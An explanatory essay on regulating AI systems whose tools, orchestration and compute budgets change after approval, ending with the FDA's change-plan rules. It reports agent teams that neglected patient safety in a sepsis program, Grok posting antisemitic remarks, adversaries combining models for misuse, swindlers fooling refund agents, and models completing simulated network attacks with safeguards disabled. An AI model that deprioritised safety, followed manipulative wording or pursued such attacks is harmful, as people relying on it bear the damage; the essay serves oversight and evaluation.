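# Regulating AI systems that change after approval: tools, orchestration and computing power added by others

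## Models, deployed systems and the changes made after approval

In several fields, a maker must get a regulator's approval before selling a product. A regulator of medical devices, for example, studies test results for one version of a device and permits the sale of that version. This works well for products that do not change after the review, but software usually does. Makers correct it, extend it and connect it to other programs for years after the first sale. AI products also change when the firms and people who use them supply new data, new tools or more freedom to act. A regulator therefore needs a change rule, fixed in advance, that separates the changes a firm may make freely from those that require new tests or a new review.

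Often one company trains an AI model, a second builds a product around it, and a third deploys the product. Any of them can change what the product does, but usually only the first can change the model.

### The model and the deployment wrapper

A *model* is a trained network, which consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the specification of how to calculate with them. An *AI system* is a model plus everything needed to use it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, examined more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that the rest of the system includes whatever takes in outside inputs, delivers outputs or connects the parts. In support, they cite Recital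 97 of the EU AI Act, which treats a model as a component that needs additions, such as a user interface, to become a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

Everything in an AI system other than the model can go under the name *deployment wrapper*. These are its main parts and settings.

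| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of each user's message |
| Retrieved documents | Add text from a database or the web to the model's input |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code, send messages or make payments |
| Permissions | Limit what the tools can reach and which actions need a person's consent |
| Memory | Keeps notes or past conversation and feeds them back to the model later |
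| Orchestration | Splits a task into steps and passes them among model calls, tools or several agents |
| Filters | Block or alter harmful inputs and outputs |
| Inference compute | The computing power a system spends when it uses the model, as opposed to the power spent on training; a larger budget allows longer reasoning or more attempts |

An *agent* is a system whose model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Engineers call the program that runs those steps a harness or scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that two products with the same model can behave quite differently because their harnesses differ. The European Commission generally treats an agent as an AI system because it will usually have some form of interface.

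Some components are hard to classify as part of the model or part of the wrapper. Some firms adapt a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it is produced by training and the model uses it to reach its answers. Filters are harder to place. Sun and colleagues' classification allows that a filter that is itself a small trained network could belong to a model, but they later treat filters bundled with a model as system components. For change control, it makes sense to put filters in the wrapper because a firm can switch one off without changing the main model's weights. Technical catalogues of change can omit this layer entirely. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026), for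 example, sorts 48 techniques and deliberately excludes output filters and human review.

Company documents add to the confusion because their titles don't reliably show what they cover. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with its Claude 3.7 model. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product. A reader who learns that a company tested "the model" still has to find out what other software was running with it.

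### A customer-service assistant in four configurations

Suppose a retailer rents access to a model and builds an assistant that answers customers' questions from its public help pages. The worst likely failure is a wrong answer, such as an incorrect deadline for returning a coat.

The retailer then connects the assistant to its customer database so that it can look up orders. The assistant can now reveal one customer's address to another. Impostors now have a reason to target the assistant, whereas before they could extract nothing of value from it.

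The next addition is a payment tool that lets the assistant issue refunds of up to $100. The assistant's mistakes can now lead to wrong payments, but an employee still approves each payment, so a faulty refund goes out only if that employee misses the error.

Finally, the retailer drops the approval step and lets the assistant work through the backlog overnight. If it handles 60 refund requests an hour for eight hours, with a limit of $100 each, it can pay out up to $48,000 before anyone checks. If it wrongly pays one request in a hundred at the full amount, the nightly loss is about $480, which the retailer may accept in return for the labour saved. The $48,000 maximum matters when a fault is systematic, for example when a swindler finds wording that works every time and shares it. Raising the refund limit to $500 takes one edit to a settings file and increases the maximum to $240,000.

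The weights never changed, so comparing the stored model before and after would show no difference. Testing the model alone would also not have settled whether the final assistant was safe, because the model by itself has no database to leak and no account to pay from. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, explains that a test of an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. Its example tests for a refund agent, which are meaningful only once the tools are in place, include checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less.

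### Baselines and the two errors

Evidence from a review covers one version of a system in one configuration, tested for certain uses. That version and configuration are the *baseline*. Without a record of it, a regulator cannot tell how much a product has changed or whether the old evidence still applies. Nobody can rely on a visible failure to show that it no longer does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, warns that a safety claim can lapse without an obvious failure, and lists new tools, new users and new tasks among the possible causes. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) treats the matter as a question of identity over time, in which a changed system at some point becomes a new one and needs its own assessment. EU law uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that reaches that point.

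The baseline a rule uses can decide the outcome. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program. They measured each version's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one score and lowered neither by more than five percentage points. In one simulation, every proposal lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated from one proposal to the next.

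If we ignore sampling noise, each such update passes when compared with the version just before it. But both scores are 1.25 points below their starting values after two updates, and 10 points below after sixteen. Drug trial researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It occurred consistently under the policy that compared each proposal only with the last approved version.

Comparing every proposal with the original version stops that slide but has another weakness. In a simulation where the proposals first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, this policy approved versions that were worse than those already in use. It had the worst error rate and average accuracy of the policies compared. Feng and colleagues got better control by testing each proposal against all previously approved versions. They assumed a constant patient population and a fixed intended use, and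 they measured a loss of accuracy, whereas the retailer's assistant gains reach. The same problem still arises, because each new permission looks small compared with last month's configuration.

A rule for reviewing changes can fail by requiring review of harmless updates or by missing dangerous ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by US government agencies, describes both problems. Requiring the full process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment, while an update that significantly alters a system's behaviour can amount to a change in the rule that the agency applies to citizens. Needless review can also reduce safety, because a firm that needs permission to edit a prompt must wait before fixing a faulty one.

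Dangers that go unnoticed often build up through a series of small changes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) considers systems that AI companies run for their own use and keep extending with further training, tools and connections. The combined gains in capability may never trigger reassessment if the company calls each step immaterial on its own.

Regression tests can also miss the danger. They check that a system still handles the tasks it used to handle, and Anthropic's guide recommends a pass rate near 100%. The retailer's assistant could pass all its original regression tests in all four configurations. Those tests cover questions about returns and deliveries, but not payments, because the assistant could not make any at the time.

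### Three questions for any change rule

The same three questions make it possible to compare rules from medicine, EU product law and US state law.

1. **What is the baseline?** It may be the weights, a whole configured system or a stated purpose. A baseline that records only the retailer's model would show no change from the first configuration to the last.
2. **Which changes trigger review?** A *trigger* is a condition, written in advance, that obliges someone to test, report or seek review again. It might be a kind of change, such as any new tool that moves money, or a measured effect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* favours measured effects: a shift in outcomes beyond a set threshold would presumptively call for more process. A threshold on average outcomes would probably miss the retailer's last step, because the average refund might look no different the next morning.
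3. **Who can see the change, and who can control it?** A duty to report a new tool achieves little if it falls on a company that cannot know the tool exists. Sun and colleagues make a related point when they tie the legal distinction between model and system to separate actors with separate "loci of control", meaning the points at which each can foresee and limit risk.

### Who makes the change

The original developer is in the best position to see a change, but may still misjudge it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in March and April 2026 to the wrapper of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, which reduced inference compute. A change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions had a bug that cleared it on every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it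 had taken earlier steps. A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. That line passed several weeks of internal tests, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed it four days after release. The underlying weights stayed the same throughout (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026).

The damage there was poorer code. A wrapper change at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did more harm. After an update on July 7, 2025 (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*), xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. The company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the language model (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). If xAI's account of its own failure is right, a review tied to the model's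 weights would not have caught the problem.

Neither a model's developer nor a *downstream firm*, meaning any firm that builds on, modifies or uses another's model, sees the whole deployed system. The retailer knows its wrapper but little about the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the same problem for medical device makers, who may lack information about how a model's developer trained, tested or updated it. The developer, in turn, knows little about how its model is used. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls from customers' systems but could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed the results. A developer in that position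 might see one refund request and never learn that the overnight approval step had been removed.

Users also make changes, often by relaxing a permission. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, so some of them had probably stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. The product and its mix of users were also changing during those months, and the data cannot separate the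 effects. People also use agents on services whose owners never agreed to them. Banks have detected personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

Some systems change themselves as they run. A few continue to learn after sale, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls their behaviour "non-stationary by design". Others keep the model's weights fixed and rewrite the harness, the software around the model. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes credit-decision agents that work this way. The designers decide in advance which kinds of edit are allowed and what test each edit must pass before use, and a log records every acceptance and refusal. They can therefore describe to a regulator, before deployment, the full set of harnesses an agent could produce. The regulator can use that description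 as a baseline and the log as a record of later changes. But a regulator who accepts the test also accepts every harness that will pass it, without seeing each one.

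## How tools, orchestration and computing budgets raise capability and risk

Researchers measure how much a wrapper matters by changing it while keeping the model fixed. By 2023 they had published many such results, but on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so a ten-point gain in mathematics could not be compared directly with a ten-point gain in general knowledge. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted the results into one unit, the amount of extra training that would have produced the same improvement.

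### A wrapper's effect in units of training compute

The *compute-equivalent gain* of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match it. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model of the same family would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

Their estimate for "chain of thought", a prompt that leads a model to write out its reasoning step by step, compares two of Google's PaLM models, both trained on 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter per token, so the model with 62 billion parameters took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the one with 540 billion took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, chain of thought improved the smaller model's score by more than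 moving to the larger model did. The estimated gain is therefore the ratio of the two models' training computation, 540/62, or about 9. Chain of thought requires no retraining, but the written reasoning can make each answer up to ten times as expensive for the user.

These are representative figures for the five types of enhancement in the survey.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost |
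|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on some mathematics benchmarks; less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Orchestration | LATS, an agent program that explores several approaches and reviews its failures | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
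| Choosing among answers | A separately trained checker picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Better training data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

The prompting and orchestration rows are the clearest evidence about wrappers, because the last row concerns the weights and Toolformer also needed a little retraining. In the LATS comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 running inside the agent program scored higher than its successor, GPT-4, did with a simple prompt, although GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train. Anyone with access to GPT-3.5 could have added the agent program.

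Letting a model make more attempts at a problem also improves its results. AlphaCode, a family of programming models, generates many candidate solutions and submits a few. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates per problem outperformed a version with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, even though the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

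There are good reasons to distrust the individual figures. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and the researchers who reported those results had some incentive to pick benchmarks that made their technique look good. The chain-of-thought estimate is probably too high because Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size. Gains also tend to be narrow. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training usually helps with most things. Davidson and colleagues lacked the data to check whether the gains from several enhancements multiply, but they probably don't.

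A more basic problem is that the compute-equivalent gain has no meaning when a model can't do the task at all without the tool. No amount of training would have let the retailer's assistant issue a refund before it had a payment tool. The measure therefore shows roughly how much a wrapper improves a model at tasks it could already attempt. It does not capture new access to databases and accounts, which caused most of the added risk in the retailer example.

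Even so, a gain of 5 or 10 at under 1% of the training cost matters for regulation. Few organisations could afford the roughly $50 million of computing power used to train GPT-4, but many can afford to write an agent program. Davidson and colleagues concluded that a regime built on monitoring large training runs would miss these enhancements. Afdideh and colleagues note that some changes alter a model's behaviour with very little compute, so legal thresholds for modified models can miss them too.

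### The same model at different token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the effect of inference compute directly. Its *More compute, more capability* tested frontier models on several benchmarks, raising the number of tokens an agent could use on each task. An agent can use the extra tokens for one long attempt, in which it finds and fixes its mistakes, or for several shorter ones.

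When the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tasks improved by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's own narrow cybersecurity tasks took the agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million, so a test capped below 10 million would have recorded all of these as failures.

The researchers also measured a *time horizon*: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models on the narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings, would take about 13 months of new releases. A customer can get roughly the same improvement by raising the token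 limit twentyfold, which takes minutes and leaves the developer's weights unchanged. This conversion is crude and holds only for one kind of task.

An AI system needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones safety evaluators most want to know about.

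Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out a complete attack, show the same effect. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of the institute's ranges. Each tenfold increase in inference compute improved performance by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. One of the ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model the institute tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could finish it at all.

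Newer models generally gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and the estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A token limit that was ample for testing last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, had already warned evaluators that recent models need large token budgets to reach their full capability.

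### The December 2026 cyber-range test

A later result is more striking but gives less evidence about wrappers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

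The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment.

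Thesis9 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power. Such a low inference cost does little to limit who could attempt a run like this, and a rule that assumed only rich organisations could afford dangerous computing budgets would be out of date.

This comparison does not isolate the wrapper's effect, because the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol have different weights. The jump from no successes to success on every attempt therefore mostly reflects better models. To measure the wrapper's share, someone would have to run GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and off, or at several budgets, changing nothing else. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker platform supports such experiments. Its users can systematically vary the prompts, tools or environment and measure the effect of each change, and operators of critical infrastructure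 can use it to study both defensive and offensive uses of a model.

### One agent and a team of nine

Orchestration can make models more capable, including at harmful tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples. Zhu and others (2024) found that teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that an adversary can combine two models, each safe by itself, to complete misuse tasks that neither completes reliably alone.

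Srinivasan and colleagues investigated a different danger, which arises without an adversary. They gave the same job to one Claude agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same Claude model. In the team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the experiment measured how the agents chose between safety and money. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody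 else, the average cost would be $1,445.

The teams made worse choices than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two least capable models. More capable models did not have larger gaps on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted the sepsis result from tests of the single agent or from the team's good result on the news task.

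The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested less often, noticed less harm and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, the single agent had an advantage of about 24 points over the team, which fell to about 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the models.

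An agent that keeps to its own assignment may be working as intended. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that freely rewrote other agents' work would also be a hazard. The problem in the sepsis task was that no agent's assignment included the safety of the whole program.

Having the agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The specification appears to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more.

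All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose software tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap, so the numbers may not carry over to other teams. They do show that changing a few lines can have a large effect. In the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead made a difference of about 26 points by itself, and the appointment consisted of instructions in a prompt. A firm could delete those instructions while tidying up its configuration. The model, the tools and the number of agents would stay the same, so a trigger based only on changes to those three would not fire.

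### Cases where the wrapper helps little

Extra inference compute does not help everywhere. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools or an agent program on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The strictest score measured how often a model would answer all four variants correctly in four tries at each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

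When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images. More reasoning presumably helps little when a model has misread the picture. Extra effort mostly made the models more consistent, since on nearly every group of questions they could give at least one right answer in 16 tries at either setting. A business that relies on every answer gains a good deal from consistency, but a person trying to misuse a model may gain less, because they can retry and discard the failures.

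AISI found another exception in HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If that is right, a larger budget might do little for an agent until someone connects a tool that lets it test its answers. Reviewing the larger budget and the new tool separately could then understate their combined effect.

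Some enhancements also lose value as models improve. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their chain-of-thought calculation with data from more recent models, the gains were smaller. Many current models already reason before they answer, so a prompt that asks for reasoning probably adds less. But the institute's newer models gained *more* from large budgets, so this is not a general trend. Even closely related models can differ. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points on the strict score at low reasoning effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18. A firm that had safely chosen low effort for the first model would have had to test that setting again for the second.

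Other wrappers reduce risk. The safety lead is the best-measured example here, and the employee who approved each of the retailer's refunds is a more familiar one. Needless review would delay such protections, so it makes more sense to require review when they are removed.

### What tests before release can predict

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggested a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a concerning level. Anthropic's 2023 policy created such a buffer by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

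A buffer works if later improvements fit inside it, but the evidence is discouraging. On the institute's cyber tasks, one setting multiplied the time horizon by seven. Nobody has good measurements of how far a new agent program, new tools and a larger budget would raise capability together, so developers who choose a buffer are largely guessing at its size.

Testing at several budgets gives firmer information. If the score stops rising as the budget grows, the evaluator has decent evidence that more tokens won't help with that kind of task under that agent program. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a minimum estimate of what the system can do. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget must be for a test to be informative. It is also trying to work out whether small-budget runs can predict the results of large-budget ones, which it lists as an open question.

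Tests before release are weakest when a later change differs in kind from what was tested. A duty to test with realistic tools helps only with tools that someone can foresee. Srinivasan and colleagues found that good behaviour by a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a team of agents. Some of the risk also depends on how others deploy the model, not on its abilities. A developer could give its model a mock payment tool and measure how often swindlers fool the model, but this wouldn't show what refund limit a retailer will set.

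The developer can publish which agent program, tools, token budget, number of agents and safeguards it used in its tests. A firm that plans to run nine agents with 50 million tokens each could then see that it can learn rather little about its own system from a test of one agent with 2.5 million tokens.

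## Medical devices: change plans approved in advance

Before a change exists to be tested, a regulator and a manufacturer can agree on what it will be, how the manufacturer will test it and what result counts as a pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the most developed system of this kind. A company that applies to sell a medical device may attach a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which lists changes it expects to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

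### The ordinary rule and the 2022 exception

Devices reach the US market by three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Far more devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for low-risk or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

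Ordinarily, a manufacturer with a 510(k) device needs a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the original application, even if the effect is not significant. The manufacturer initially decides which changes need a submission or supplement, and records smaller ones in its own files.

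A manufacturer would ordinarily have to apply before releasing even an improved model, because a model retrained to detect more disease has changed the device's effectiveness. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplements (applications to change an approved device) for 1,678 devices with premarket approval by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. Approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. Many manufacturers therefore "locked" their models, meaning that they sold a fixed version. A locked model can lose accuracy as patients, scanners and clinical practice change.

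The FDA first proposed change plans in a 2019 discussion paper about AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code). Under that section, a manufacturer does not need a supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan.

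Congress allows the FDA to authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective *without* any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor device onto the market by promising to repair it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

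Another provision requires a manufacturer that uses a different company's device as its predicate to compare its own product with that device as it was before any changes under the plan. Without this requirement, the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues simulated could spread through a chain of products from different companies. An updated version can still serve as a predicate, though, once it has gone through a new 510(k) of its own.

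The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the practical details. The agency reissued it on August 18, 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens. The 2025 version keeps the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same decision path and patient-monitor example as the 2024 text. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the statute, but departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell.

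### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It accepts three broad types:

- **Better measured performance**, usually by retraining the model on new data from the same kind of patient and the same kind of signal.
- **New inputs or compatible equipment**, such as another make of scanner, an updated operating system or an added data field like the patient's age.
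- **Certain changes in use**, such as a claim about a particular group within the original patient population, once the manufacturer has enough data on that group.

The manufacturer must also explain whether each change will be installed on devices in use automatically or only after a person approves it, and whether it will be the same everywhere or vary between hospitals or patients. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including plans for devices that learn continuously, but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on how much these updates can change the device.

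The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will build, test and release each change. It has four components. Data management covers the source of new data, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people who train the model. Retraining practices cover which parts of the software may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or evidence that incoming data have drifted. Performance evaluation sets the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks. Update procedures cover installation, notices to users, new labelling, monitoring after release and, where appropriate, a way to return to the previous version.

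The FDA wants performance evaluation to cover the whole device where applicable, including properties that the change wasn't meant to affect. It also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with the original device and the previous version. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and keep the change out of the product.

A manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. This is sensible, but the company that wants to release the update also decides why the test failed. Repeated tests on the same patients create another problem, because developers gradually learn which changes score well on that set. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will prevent this but does not prescribe a method.

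In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the device with each change to the device with none, considers how one change might affect another, and estimates the effect of making them all. The FDA therefore sees the estimated combined effect of the planned changes before the first one is made, but not the effect of combinations that include changes outside the plan.

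A table in the plan should connect every listed change to the methods that support it. Retraining and a new camera might share a procedure for notifying users but need different test data. If the manufacturer can't fill in a cell, it doesn't yet know how to test that change.

### The decision path

When a manufacturer with an authorised plan wants to change its device, it works through these questions.

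| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan list this change? | Go to the next question | Apply the ordinary rule, under which the change may or may not need a new submission |
| Did the manufacturer follow the protocol, and did the change meet the pass marks? | Record the change and release it without a new submission | A new submission is probably necessary before release |

The two "no" answers have different consequences because a plan contains only changes that would generally have needed a submission anyway. A change outside the plan might be trivial, such as a corrected spelling in a menu, and the ordinary rule lets the manufacturer make it without a submission. A listed change that misses its pass mark loses its exemption, so the manufacturer usually has to make a submission, as it would have without a plan.

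If a manufacturer changes a device in a way that breaks its authorised plan, the FDA would generally treat the resulting device as "adulterated and misbranded". Shipping such a device across state lines is illegal, and the manufacturer risks seizure of the goods or a court injunction. A manufacturer does not violate its plan by deciding not to make a planned change, and it may also choose to file a normal submission for a change that the plan covers.

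Manufacturers can't expand the plan without telling the FDA either. The FDA expects most revisions to the plan to need a new submission, and its authorisation letter identifies the plan by title and version number. There are therefore two baselines to track: the device the FDA reviewed and the version of the plan it authorised.

The FDA doesn't make a new judgement when the manufacturer releases an update covered by the approved plan. If the manufacturer later applies to make a different change, it must summarise the updates already made so that the agency understands the current device. Even then, the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. It mainly influences them when it decides whether the plan's pass marks are strict enough.

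### A patient monitor with numbers

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes that the software detects. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the figures below are illustrative.

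Suppose the original software has a sensitivity of 90%, and the plan allows a *non-inferiority margin* of three percentage points. The manufacturer must then show, with statistical confidence, that the new version's sensitivity is no more than three points below the original's. It must also show a significant fall in false alarms.

The manufacturer tests both versions on the same 1,000 unstable episodes and 10,000 hours of data from stable patients.

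| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable episodes detected, out of 1,000 | 900 | 895 |
| Stable hours with a false alarm, out of 10,000 | 800 | 500 |

False alarms fall from 8% to 5% of stable hours, far too large a difference to be chance in a sample this size. Sensitivity falls by half a percentage point. To judge whether the true fall could exceed three points, the manufacturer looks at the episodes on which the versions disagree. Suppose the retrained version misses 30 episodes that the original caught and catches 25 that the original missed. With *b* = 30, *c* = 25 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about 0.74 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly −2 to +1 points. The whole interval is above −3, so the update passes. The manufacturer revises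 the labelling, tells users, files the evidence and releases the new version.

With only 200 unstable episodes, the same proportions would give 180 detections for the original and 179 for the retrained version. The estimated loss would still be half a percentage point, but the interval would run from about −3.7 to +2.7. The update would fail because the manufacturer had too little evidence to rule out an unacceptable loss. Because the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, it has a reason to collect enough data.

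Setting the margin also requires a judgement about patients. In a hospital with 1,000 unstable episodes a year, a three-point loss would mean 30 more missed episodes. The FDA might accept that risk if staff respond better to a monitor that raises fewer false alarms. Whether the trade is worthwhile is a clinical question, and the company and the FDA must settle it in the plan, before anyone has a finished update to defend.

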